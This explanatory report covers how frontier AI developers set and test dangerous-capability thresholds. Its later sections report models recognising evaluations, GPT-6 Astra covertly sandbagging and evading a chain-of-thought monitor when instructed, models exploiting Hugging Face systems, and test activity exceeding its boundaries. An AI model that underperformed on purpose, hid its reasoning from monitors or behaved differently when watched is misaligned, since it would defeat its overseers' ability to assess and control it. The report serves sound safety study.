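# Dangerous-capability thresholds for frontier AI: which capabilities trigger stronger governance

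## What a capability threshold is and how one is chosen

A dangerous-capability threshold describes, in advance, an ability that would call for stronger safeguards or outside oversight if an AI model had it. These thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. They concern very large-scale harm, such as an engineered epidemic, an attack on a country's infrastructure or a loss of human control over the AI. Companies wrote the first ones for themselves in 2023, and California now requires the largest developers to publish theirs. A company whose model crosses a threshold may have to delay the model's release or stop training it.

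### The if-then structure

A working threshold has a named capability, a test for it, and a safeguard required once a model has the capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a typical example. The capability is giving someone with only basic technical training meaningfully more help towards making a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools of 2021 would have given. OpenAI runs automated tests for this, each with an indicative threshold, which is a score set in advance that suggests the model may have the capability. If doubt remains, OpenAI can gather slower evidence, such as laboratory studies or experts' attempts to get harmful help from the model. If the model has the capability, OpenAI must tighten security while developing the model and add protections against misuse before releasing it. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and advises OpenAI's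 leadership, which can accept or reject the advice.

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each area it tracks. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and it then requires safeguards before release. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent, and it then requires safeguards during development too. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models, so its rule was to halt further development until it had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first model at the Critical level, in cybersecurity. By then OpenAI had begun rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

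Setting a threshold before any model is near it keeps a developer from investing in protections years too early or starting on them too late, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Incentives are another reason to set the threshold early. A company that waits until the model is finished decides what counts as dangerous when it has the most to lose from a delay.

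### Compute, risk and outcome as triggers

The simplest alternative to a capability threshold is a compute threshold, which is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, an outsider with the records can check it, and it stays the same even if the model underperforms on a test. Lawmakers therefore use compute figures to decide which models a law covers. But compute is a crude measure of danger, and it is getting cruder. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning had let it reach new capabilities with less training than before. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes an illustrative year in which developers use three times the compute and get three times as much out of each unit, for a ninefold gain overall. A compute threshold would register only the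 threefold increase in compute. Compute figures also don't show which subjects a model is good at, so a model that excels at virology could have the same figure as one that excels at French.

Risk thresholds directly address what people care about, the likelihood and severity of harm. Severity is easier to specify. OpenAI reserves its Preparedness Framework for harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. For its legal duties, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Likelihood is harder to estimate. Nuclear engineers can draw on decades of component failure records, but AI developers mostly have expert opinion, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, so two careful analysts could disagree about whether the same model crosses a threshold.

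Meta uses outcome thresholds. It starts from a specific catastrophe, such as the spread of known weapons to people with little skill, and asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" a route to it. This accounts for factors that a capability test misses, including how Meta plans to release the model and whether an attacker could manage without it. However, Meta's model no longer "uniquely" enables the outcome once a rival has released a similar one, even though the rival's release makes the world no safer.

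Capability thresholds fall between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. Testers can observe what a model does without guessing how many people would want to misuse it. But they need a model to test, so the result comes later than a compute figure, and a poor test can miss a capability the model has. A model may also cross the threshold and never hurt anyone, because the safeguards hold or because nobody tries to misuse it.

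### From a research proposal to a dozen policies

Toby Shevlane and colleagues laid much of the groundwork in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), which proposed that developers test separately whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it is inclined to use them. The results would inform decisions about training, release and security. That same year METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a company policy built on such tests.

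In September 2023, Anthropic published the first policy that tied each level of AI capability to a set of required protections, which it called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, Anthropic also committed to pause if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its own framework later that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write policies of this kind, and four more joined afterwards.

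METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares, clause by clause, the twelve policies that existed by 2025. All twelve include protections for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight state conditions for halting development. The policies from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no thresholds, so a published safety policy does not always specify a capability that triggers stronger governance.

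The policies also cover different domains, as the table below shows for seven large developers. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI follow METR's comparison of December 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Policy | Weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Misalignment or loss of control | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
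| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological, known and novel | No threshold of its own | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Chemical and biological | Yes | Yes | Under research | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | CBRN | Yes | Within loss of control | Yes, mostly exploratory | Exploratory |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
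| Meta (as of December 2025) | Chemical and biological | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft (as of December 2025) | CBRN | Yes | Yes, within advanced autonomy | Only as advanced autonomy | No |
| Amazon (as of December 2025) | CBRN | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI (as of December 2025) | CBRN | Yes | No | Yes | No |

OpenAI has two rows because it has two frameworks. It wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and it uses the Preparedness Framework for its own decisions. Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic's thresholds have been part of a set of recommendations for the whole industry. A separate, more modest list covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do.

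Every company in the table covers weapons, but they agree less on the capabilities in the columns further right. Two of them made opposite changes on persuasion in 2025. OpenAI dropped it in April, and in September *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind was adding "harmful manipulation". Both companies were looking at much the same technology, so the difference must come largely from how they choose what to track.

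### OpenAI's five tests for tracking a capability

OpenAI has published its criteria for that choice, which it says draw partly on Meta's framework. It tracks a capability only if the risk passes all five:

1. **Plausible.** There is an identifiable chain of cause and effect from the capability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
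3. **Severe.** The harm could reach the bar of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those people using the tools of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it after the triggering event.

An invented example is a model that lets one person start runs on forty sound banks in a morning by spreading tailored rumours among their depositors. This capability passes four of the five tests but goes untracked because it fails the test of measurability. It is plausible, since frightened customers can move their savings by phone. The failures could well do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The outcome is arguably net new, because rumours have emptied banks for centuries, but not forty at a time on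 one person's budget. The harm would also be done within hours. However, testers could not stage the panic, and asking volunteers whether they believe a rumour may reveal little about what depositors do when their neighbours are queuing to withdraw money.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a harm is excluded if it fails any one criterion, however bad it would be. Mowshowitz preferred to treat unknown unknowns as a separate threat category, which doesn't require anyone to identify the danger first. The bank example suggests that the objection is strongest for measurability, because whether a risk meets that criterion depends on the state of testing rather than the size of the danger. The Frontier Model Forum's list of features that qualify a risk for these policies is close to OpenAI's but omits measurability. It includes added risk, severity,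 credibility, and speed or irreversibility.

OpenAI also studies five capabilities that it does not formally track, which it calls Research Categories: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Some of these can still require a response. If a model sandbags, for example, OpenAI either finds a way to bring out its real ability or assumes a cautious upper estimate of its score. But the categories have no High or Critical level, so no capability in them can halt a model's development by itself.

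The argument for requiring thresholds to be measurable is that a threshold nobody can test for will never trigger anything. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic nonetheless keeps thresholds for which it says it cannot specify the deciding tests in detail, and recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety instead. This approach covers more dangers, but Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ a good deal on what counts as a strong argument.

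Developers also choose how many levels to have. OpenAI's first framework also had Low and Medium levels, which the company removed in 2025 because they had played no part in its operations. Mowshowitz regretted the change because the lower levels had helped people see how far along the scale a model was. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, calls for at least one risk tier that the model has not reached. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's highest tier repeats the wording of Critical, the level Astra has met, so OpenAI will presumably have to write a higher one.

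### Two thresholds in sequence

A model that crosses a capability threshold can still be fit for release if safeguards reduce its risk enough. In the Frontier Model Forum's account, a model crosses an enabling capability threshold when it has an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released it without further protection. The developer then adds safeguards and checks whether the remaining risk meets an acceptable deployment threshold. A parallel threshold applies to further training. A company that releases a model rated High has therefore not necessarily broken its own rules.

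The capability threshold is usually defined much more precisely than the standard for release. The Forum quotes release standards that require safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk (OpenAI), "appropriately mitigate" it (Amazon) or "effectively reduce" it (Microsoft), none of which gives a number. An earlier edition of METR's comparison, from March 2025, noted that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

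Whether a model crosses a threshold can then depend on what the company compares it with. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021 in OpenAI's weapons threshold, stays the same as technology improves. A marginal baseline counts only the risk the model adds to that from everything else already available. Companies have a fair argument for using a marginal baseline, because withholding a model achieves little if a rival has released the same capability without safeguards. The drawback is that small increases in risk can compound, which the Forum calls "risk creep". If each of ten releases raises the chance of an attack by 5% over the release before it, no single increase looks alarming, but the chance rises by more than 60% in total.

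OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release, but only if it confirms the release, judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the rival. Google has similarly reserved the right to adjust its security levels when a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of models already in wide use.

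### Safeguards, and security for model weights

OpenAI groups safeguards by whether the danger comes from a malicious user or from the model itself. A developer can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use and cutting off people who abuse it, or restricting access to trusted users. It can guard against a model that acts harmfully by limiting the model's tools and permissions, overseeing its actions, or gathering evidence that it reliably follows instructions. The same capability level can call for different protections in different domains. A High rating in biology or cybersecurity calls for security controls and misuse safeguards. In cybersecurity, it also calls for protection against the model itself when OpenAI uses the model widely in-house. A High rating in AI research calls for only security controls.

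Developers combine these measures because none is fully reliable. Anthropic (2026), on its page of policy updates, describes a design with four layers. Access controls tailor protections to the customer. Classifiers, which are smaller AI models trained to spot dangerous content, screen requests and answers. A slower analysis then looks for what the classifiers missed, and a response team closes newly discovered jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. All of these measures take resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new internal monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

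Nearly all of these protections fail if someone steals the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief can run the model on other machines, with no classifier or monitor in the way, and can train the refusals out of it. Eleven of the twelve policies that METR compared therefore include security for weights, and several discussions of thresholds borrow a scale from the research institute RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels by the attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

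- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and insiders.
- **SL4:** the standard operations of the world's leading cyber powers.
- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable of those powers.

Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security at roughly SL4 for two of its thresholds, which cover novel chemical and biological weapons and automated research. For known weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. Anthropic's own plan for novel weapons is less strict than its advice to the industry. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures to a wider range of uses.

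## How evaluators judge whether a model is near a threshold

These safeguards depend on someone judging whether a model has reached or is close to a threshold. Testers can't observe the harm itself, for example by asking volunteers to make a weapon or letting a model attack a real power grid, so they test a safer substitute and infer from the result how dangerous the model is.

### From threat model to decision

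Evaluators start with a threat model, a specific account of who could use the model to cause harm and how. Nearly everything about the test depends on the choice of attacker. A lone novice has a chatbot subscription and a few tricks for getting round refusals, while a state programme may have a stolen copy of the model's weights and the staff to retrain it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released that September, covers attackers from lone individuals to state programmes, as well as AI agents acting on their own.

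Testers next ask which step on the route stops people today. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide to industry practice, calls such a step a "bottleneck". For known biological weapons, OpenAI hypothesizes that a main bottleneck is practical laboratory skill, especially working out why an experiment failed. If a model cannot supply the missing skill, the attacker remains stuck, whatever other help it gives. This inference fails if the experts picked the wrong bottleneck, or if testers examine each model alone and an attacker combines two, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out.

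The test has to approximate the bottleneck without creating the danger. For one OpenAI test, scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures from their own laboratory work and invented realistic mistakes in carrying them out. The model gets a description of the failed result and has to find and fix the mistake. The procedures are not available online, so a model can't answer from memorized text.

To provide a comparison for the model's score, OpenAI also gave the questions to 12 independent experts and used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as the indicative threshold. With twelve people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best person's score, so one unusually strong or tired expert could move the threshold. Some thresholds are based on less evidence. For three new tests of biological design, in which a model must predict unpublished laboratory results, OpenAI chose provisional thresholds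 with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts, and it describes the choice as difficult.

Setting the threshold at expert level makes sense if the danger begins only when a novice with a model performs about as well as an expert. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this is an assumption. A novice might become dangerous with less help. On the other hand, a model that answers questions as well as a virologist doesn't give its user a virologist's laboratory skills. OpenAI wants its tests to have both high precision, so that most of the models they flag are dangerous, and high recall, so that they flag nearly all dangerous models. Lowering a threshold improves recall but reduces precision.

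Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability, and the threat model determines how much effort is enough. OpenAI uses the model's highest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, meaning software that gives a model tools and keeps it working through a long task. Before releasing a model's weights, testers would also need to train it further on the dangerous subject (fine-tuning), because attackers could do the same. A test can also be too short. In one supervised cyber assessment, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

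At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group bases its judgment on a Capabilities Report, which gives the test scores and anything that affects how far to trust them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frontier developers keep the testing team separate from the team that builds the model. Some also write down their methods and scoring rules beforehand, which makes it harder to shift the standard after seeing the results. But because the field is young, testers often discover a test's flaws only while running it, after the rules are set.

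Outsiders have little basis for predicting these decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 17% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes how a company sets its thresholds and ties them to safeguards. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 39%. The standard is demanding for such a new field. The study also graded written commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its score.

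### What each kind of evidence supports

Question sets are the quickest way to gather evidence. A developer can run hundreds of questions on a new model within days and compare the result with earlier models' scores. That may be enough for a model well behind the most capable ones. If it scores lower on every question set than a model the developer already considers safe, it is probably safe too. But answering a question about a procedure is very different from carrying it out, and the score doesn't reflect obstacles outside the model, such as the difficulty of obtaining restricted materials.

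Agent tasks come closer to the harm. Evaluators give the model tools and a goal, and it has to do the work, for example by finding a flaw in a program and using it to reach a protected file. Success is easy to verify because only a working attack reaches the file. It shows that the model can do that piece of work unaided, though a real operation involves much more.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. They can follow up a surprising answer and notice an ability that nobody wrote a question about. The results depend heavily on who the specialists are and how long they have, so it is hard to compare models.

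Controlled uplift trials directly measure what most misuse thresholds describe. Researchers give some novices the model and others only ordinary online resources, set both groups the same safe task, and compare their success rates. The Frontier Model Forum considers such simulations the most direct widely available measure of risk. But they are slow and expensive, and a small trial can miss a real effect because of statistical noise. Researchers also give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find. The Forum suggests running trials periodically to gauge the state of the technology, rather than for every model, so a company may have to infer a new model's uplift from an older one's.

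Real-world incidents provide direct evidence of what a model can do, without a proxy. In August 2026, OpenAI said its work on stronger safeguards was urgent because of the preliminary evidence about Astra and an incident in which OpenAI models exploited systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An incident can prove that a model can cause trouble outside a laboratory, but it comes too late to prevent the first harm. A lack of known incidents proves little, since attackers rarely disclose which model they used.

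Testing can itself cause incidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found cases where model activity went beyond the boundaries of a test. Cyber tests by outside groups sometimes use lowered safeguards to measure a model's underlying ability, so an accurate test of a dangerous model can need nearly as much containment as the model itself.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

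One clear success can show that a model has an ability, but failures cannot show with the same certainty that it lacks one, because a better prompt, another tool or one more try might have worked. A low score by itself shows only that evaluators did not find the ability.

A model that fails every attempt in testing may still be able to do the task. Suppose a model fails a task in 20 independent attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20, which is 5% when p is about 14%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 14%. To lower that bound to 1%, they would need about 300 attempts without a success.

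Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of tries. An attacker with 50 independent tries has about a 92% chance of at least one success, because the chance of 50 failures in a row is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Yet the same model would fail every try in the 20-try test about 36% of the time.

Whether an attacker could realistically make fifty tries depends on the kind of attack. An attacker can often find out quickly whether a program for breaking into a computer works. A failed laboratory procedure may waste weeks and materials, and a novice may not even know that it failed. Repeated tries also help less when they all fail for the same reason. Still, the security firm Irregular found that Astra solved nine of ten long cyber scenarios at least once, although its average success rate was 59%. The nine out of ten is the better guide to what a patient attacker could do.

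This uncertainty is why companies act when they "cannot rule out" a capability. OpenAI used those words about Astra and the Critical cybersecurity threshold in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice dated 7 August. The company had reached that conclusion the night before. Although testing was still under way, it paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and set up monitoring of all the model's work as an agent. By the release on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

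Acting early makes sense because a false alarm causes a developer only some delay and needless precautions, while a missed danger could lead to deaths or leave a dangerous model's weights poorly guarded during the weeks of testing. But precautions also have drawbacks, especially for legitimate users such as biologists whose questions the model refuses. A company that always acts on doubt may also never learn whether the danger was real. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution and acknowledges that further laboratory studies may change that conclusion.

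In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of relying on tests specified in advance. Anthropic argued that predefined tests could miss new dangers or flag a model too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Under the revised policy, a lack of evidence no longer counts in the model's favour. The drawback is that Anthropic has more discretion, because it judges for itself whether the case is good enough.

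### How scores mislead

Poor prompts, missing tools, short time limits and faulty questions all lower a model's score and make it look weaker than it is. OpenAI, for example, replaced one set of AI-research problems partly because some were impossible to solve under the test conditions.

Refusals can greatly lower a model's score. A hypothetical model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 40 would score 40% if refusals count as failures, 67% if testers leave them out, and 80% if they count as successes. OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which gives a cautious upper estimate, while SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that tested Astra, leaves them out. On one biology test, OpenAI's adjustment raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past an indicative threshold of 80%.

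*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a related problem that outside evaluators had with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Flagged prompts never reached the model. Evaluators who used Anthropic's API could score those tasks as failures or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer them, but neither choice measures what Fable 5 can do.

Testers can avoid much of this trouble by using a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals removed. But this version is not always stronger. On one protein-prediction test, Astra's helpful-only version scored slightly lower than the ordinary one, and OpenAI used the higher score.

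Contamination, by contrast, makes a model look stronger. It occurs when the training data includes the test material or something very similar. In one cyber task, OpenAI gave Astra a known software flaw to exploit. Astra failed, but then succeeded using a different flaw it recalled from the public record. OpenAI also built a newer version of the test using only flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cut-off. Answers can also leak through the test software. One biology test asked models to pick out the working proteins from a group of five, without revealing that only one worked. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from a software label containing the phrase "single_true".

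A test becomes saturated when models score so highly that it no longer separates them. It can still show that a model is above a threshold, but not how far above or whether the model is approaching a higher one. For this reason, OpenAI has retired both tests it used for High capability in cybersecurity. A harder replacement can again show when a model is approaching a threshold, but the developer has to rerun older models on it to see a trend.

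### Models that recognise tests or hold back

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers look for signs of this in the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of an evaluation in about half of its samples at the highest effort setting. Because of that rate and a testing period of only three days, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra often considered whether a scenario was simulated, but could not yet tell how much this influenced the model's behaviour.

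Anthropic has seen the same trend, reporting in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Based on its internal representations, the patterns of activity inside it, the model also appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

For capability thresholds, the main concern is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A model that did this on a test of dangerous abilities would seem safer than it is, and its developer might release it with too few safeguards. There is little sign so far of models sandbagging without instructions. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found no instances, but this is reassuring only if the monitoring would have detected sandbagging.

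OpenAI's experiments with Astra cast doubt on whether evaluators can rely on its chain of thought to reveal sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI instructed models to underperform on a set of questions and conceal it. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly every time, but caught Astra in only about one case in ten. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

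The problem extends beyond sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they concern what Astra could do more than what it tends to do. A developer that relies on a monitor needs to know both. In other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also saw no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

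OpenAI's rule for dealing with sandbagging helps only if the company notices that a model is doing it. Testers have some partial checks. The Frontier Model Forum mentions cross-checking a model's answers and looking for unusual patterns in its reasoning, and it advises further testing when a score is unexpectedly low. For example, a model that does badly in virology but well in every neighbouring subject warrants further testing.

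### Safety margins and retesting

Because tests can understate a model's ability and models improve between tests, a developer needs to act before test results reach the threshold. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold, and for testers to use 1% of compute on elicitation. Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024. It had found that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced, and it considered the science of evaluation too immature to predict the right buffer confidently. Testers instead had to match the effort they expected from real adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results.

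Anthropic had a point that a sixfold buffer gives false precision if nobody knows how quickly a particular ability grows. The same margin could be generous for one skill and useless for another that appears suddenly. But this uncertainty is also a reason to have a margin. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include one because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Outsiders also lost a number they could hold the company to, and an informal estimate is much harder to check.

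A margin has to cover the gap between one test and the next. In the same revision, Anthropic scheduled a full reassessment for every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts gains in efficiency as well as raw calculation. With that schedule, a margin of less than fourfold could let a model cross the threshold before the next test. Anthropic also scheduled a reassessment for every six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training. The limit had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of better testing. The 2026 policy instead schedules a report on overall risk every three to six months, with a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model.

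A developer's models can improve substantially in three months. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI responded by planning and testing as though each new model could reach High. Choosing the right interval between evaluations matters less under this approach, because the company prepares for the higher level before it has the score. However, it will also spend money on preparations that some models turn out not to need.

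Test results can go out of date even when the model stays the same. Users often find better prompts and tools soon after a release, and within a few months they may be able to bring out an ability that testers could not. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests allowing for such improvements or treating a test result as valid for a limited time. Once a model's weights are public, though, the developer cannot recall downloaded copies if a later test finds a dangerous capability.

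## Helping novices make known chemical and biological weapons

The first capability threshold to trigger stronger safeguards in practice was helping people with little training make known chemical or biological weapons. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each tightened protections on a model because they could not rule out that it had reached this threshold. The evidence since then has been mixed. Models outscore specialists on most written tests of laboratory knowledge, but in the largest published laboratory trial, novices with AI completed the core work about as rarely as those with only the internet.

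### How three companies word the threshold

Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describe much the same danger, but they differ on whom the model helps and what that help must lead to.

| Company | Who gets the help | What the help leads to | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None given |
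| OpenAI, High level (April 2025) | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | The tools of 2021 |
| Google (April 2026) | Actors with low to medium resources | More expected harm at a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

These differences could matter in a close case. OpenAI's wording covers only creating the weapon, while Anthropic's also includes deploying it, so a model that helped only with production could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Google describes attackers by their resources instead of their education, so a rich beginner who counts as a novice for OpenAI may fall outside Google's definition.

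Google's threshold also depends on expected harm, which combines how bad an attack would be with how likely it is, so it is partly a risk threshold. A year earlier, Google's wording was closer to a pure capability threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025), which collects six companies' definitions, quotes it as covering models that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with scientific procedures that have both peaceful and harmful uses. In April 2026, Google also added a lower level, with lighter versions of the same protections, for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

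All six companies in the brief had some version of the novice threshold, and several also had thresholds for experts. The Frontier Model Forum found full agreement only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people.

The main reason for starting with novices is that there are so many of them. Few people have the training to make a biological weapon, and a model adds little to their ability to make a known one. Far more people have a science degree but lack the experience, and if a model could make up for that, there would be many more potential attackers. OpenAI accordingly describes the danger as more frequent attacks by non-state groups using known agents.

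Novices are also easier to study. Teams of experts are harder to recruit, and success at new research is harder to judge than success at an established procedure, according to a post by one of the laboratory trial's organisers (METR, 2026).

But complete beginners need the most help, so a model might make someone with a little laboratory experience dangerous before it reaches a threshold set for novices. Microsoft's scale, as the Forum quotes it, allows for this by counting help for a trained expert with a known weapon as Medium, help for someone with a general science education as High, and a much lower barrier for a low-skilled person as Critical.

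None of the companies gives a figure for how much help is "significant" or "meaningful", and the Forum acknowledges that developers have to use their own judgment. The Forum also treats the threshold mainly as a reason to investigate further or add safeguards, since information alone doesn't give an attacker a laboratory or dangerous materials.

### Acting without proof

Until about 2025, companies could argue that their models were below this threshold because the models did worse than biologists on biology tests. That argument failed when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, a result METR cites as the background to the trial. A high score did not prove that a novice could use the model to make a weapon, but companies could no longer rule that out by pointing to low scores.

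Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which no earlier model had needed. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had passed the capability threshold for ASL-3, but under a rule it had adopted in October 2024, that uncertainty was enough to require the protections. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 the same day under ASL-2 protections.

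According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began putting the measures in place while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still did not need them, because it expected a model in the near future might.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer to carry out tasks. The company treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards. It described the decision as precautionary, saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

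A year later, Google had not declared that any of its models had reached its own critical level. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that evaluations throughout development showed its models had not reached that level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). King added that Google would not launch a model that was reaching the level without appropriate protections. Google's models do not necessarily know less biology than its competitors'. Google may have decided that its models would not add enough expected harm to reach the level, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI acted because they were unsure.

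One practical argument for acting early is that safeguards take time to build. METR estimates that the recent classifiers for weapons-related content probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that waited for a trial to prove the danger would have to delay its release or protect the model with untested filters. Using filters early also gives the company time to learn which legitimate questions they block by mistake.

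### Astra's scores on four written tests

OpenAI has kept its later leading models at High, including GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It based that decision largely on four tests of whether a model can supply practical laboratory skill. OpenAI considers the lack of that skill a main obstacle for novices.

- **Multimodal virology troubleshooting** has 322 questions from SecureBio, some with images. Each describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The 36 virologists who tried the test averaged 22.1%.
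- **ProtocolQA Open-Ended** has 108 questions about published procedures into which the question writers inserted a glaring error. The model has to explain how to fix it. Nineteen scientists with PhDs provided the comparison.
- **Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting** has 60 multiple-choice questions about things that people usually learn only by doing the work or by knowing someone who has.
- **TroubleshootingBench** has 156 questions about the unpublished procedures described earlier.

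For three of the tests, OpenAI uses roughly the 80th-percentile expert's score as the indicative threshold. The tacit-knowledge threshold is a score of 80, which the experts would get as a group if they submitted their most common answer to each question.

| Test | Threshold from experts | Astra's raw score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
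| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra is above the experts' threshold in virology and on TroubleshootingBench, and below it on ProtocolQA, whichever score OpenAI uses. On the tacit-knowledge test, the result depends on how refusals are counted.

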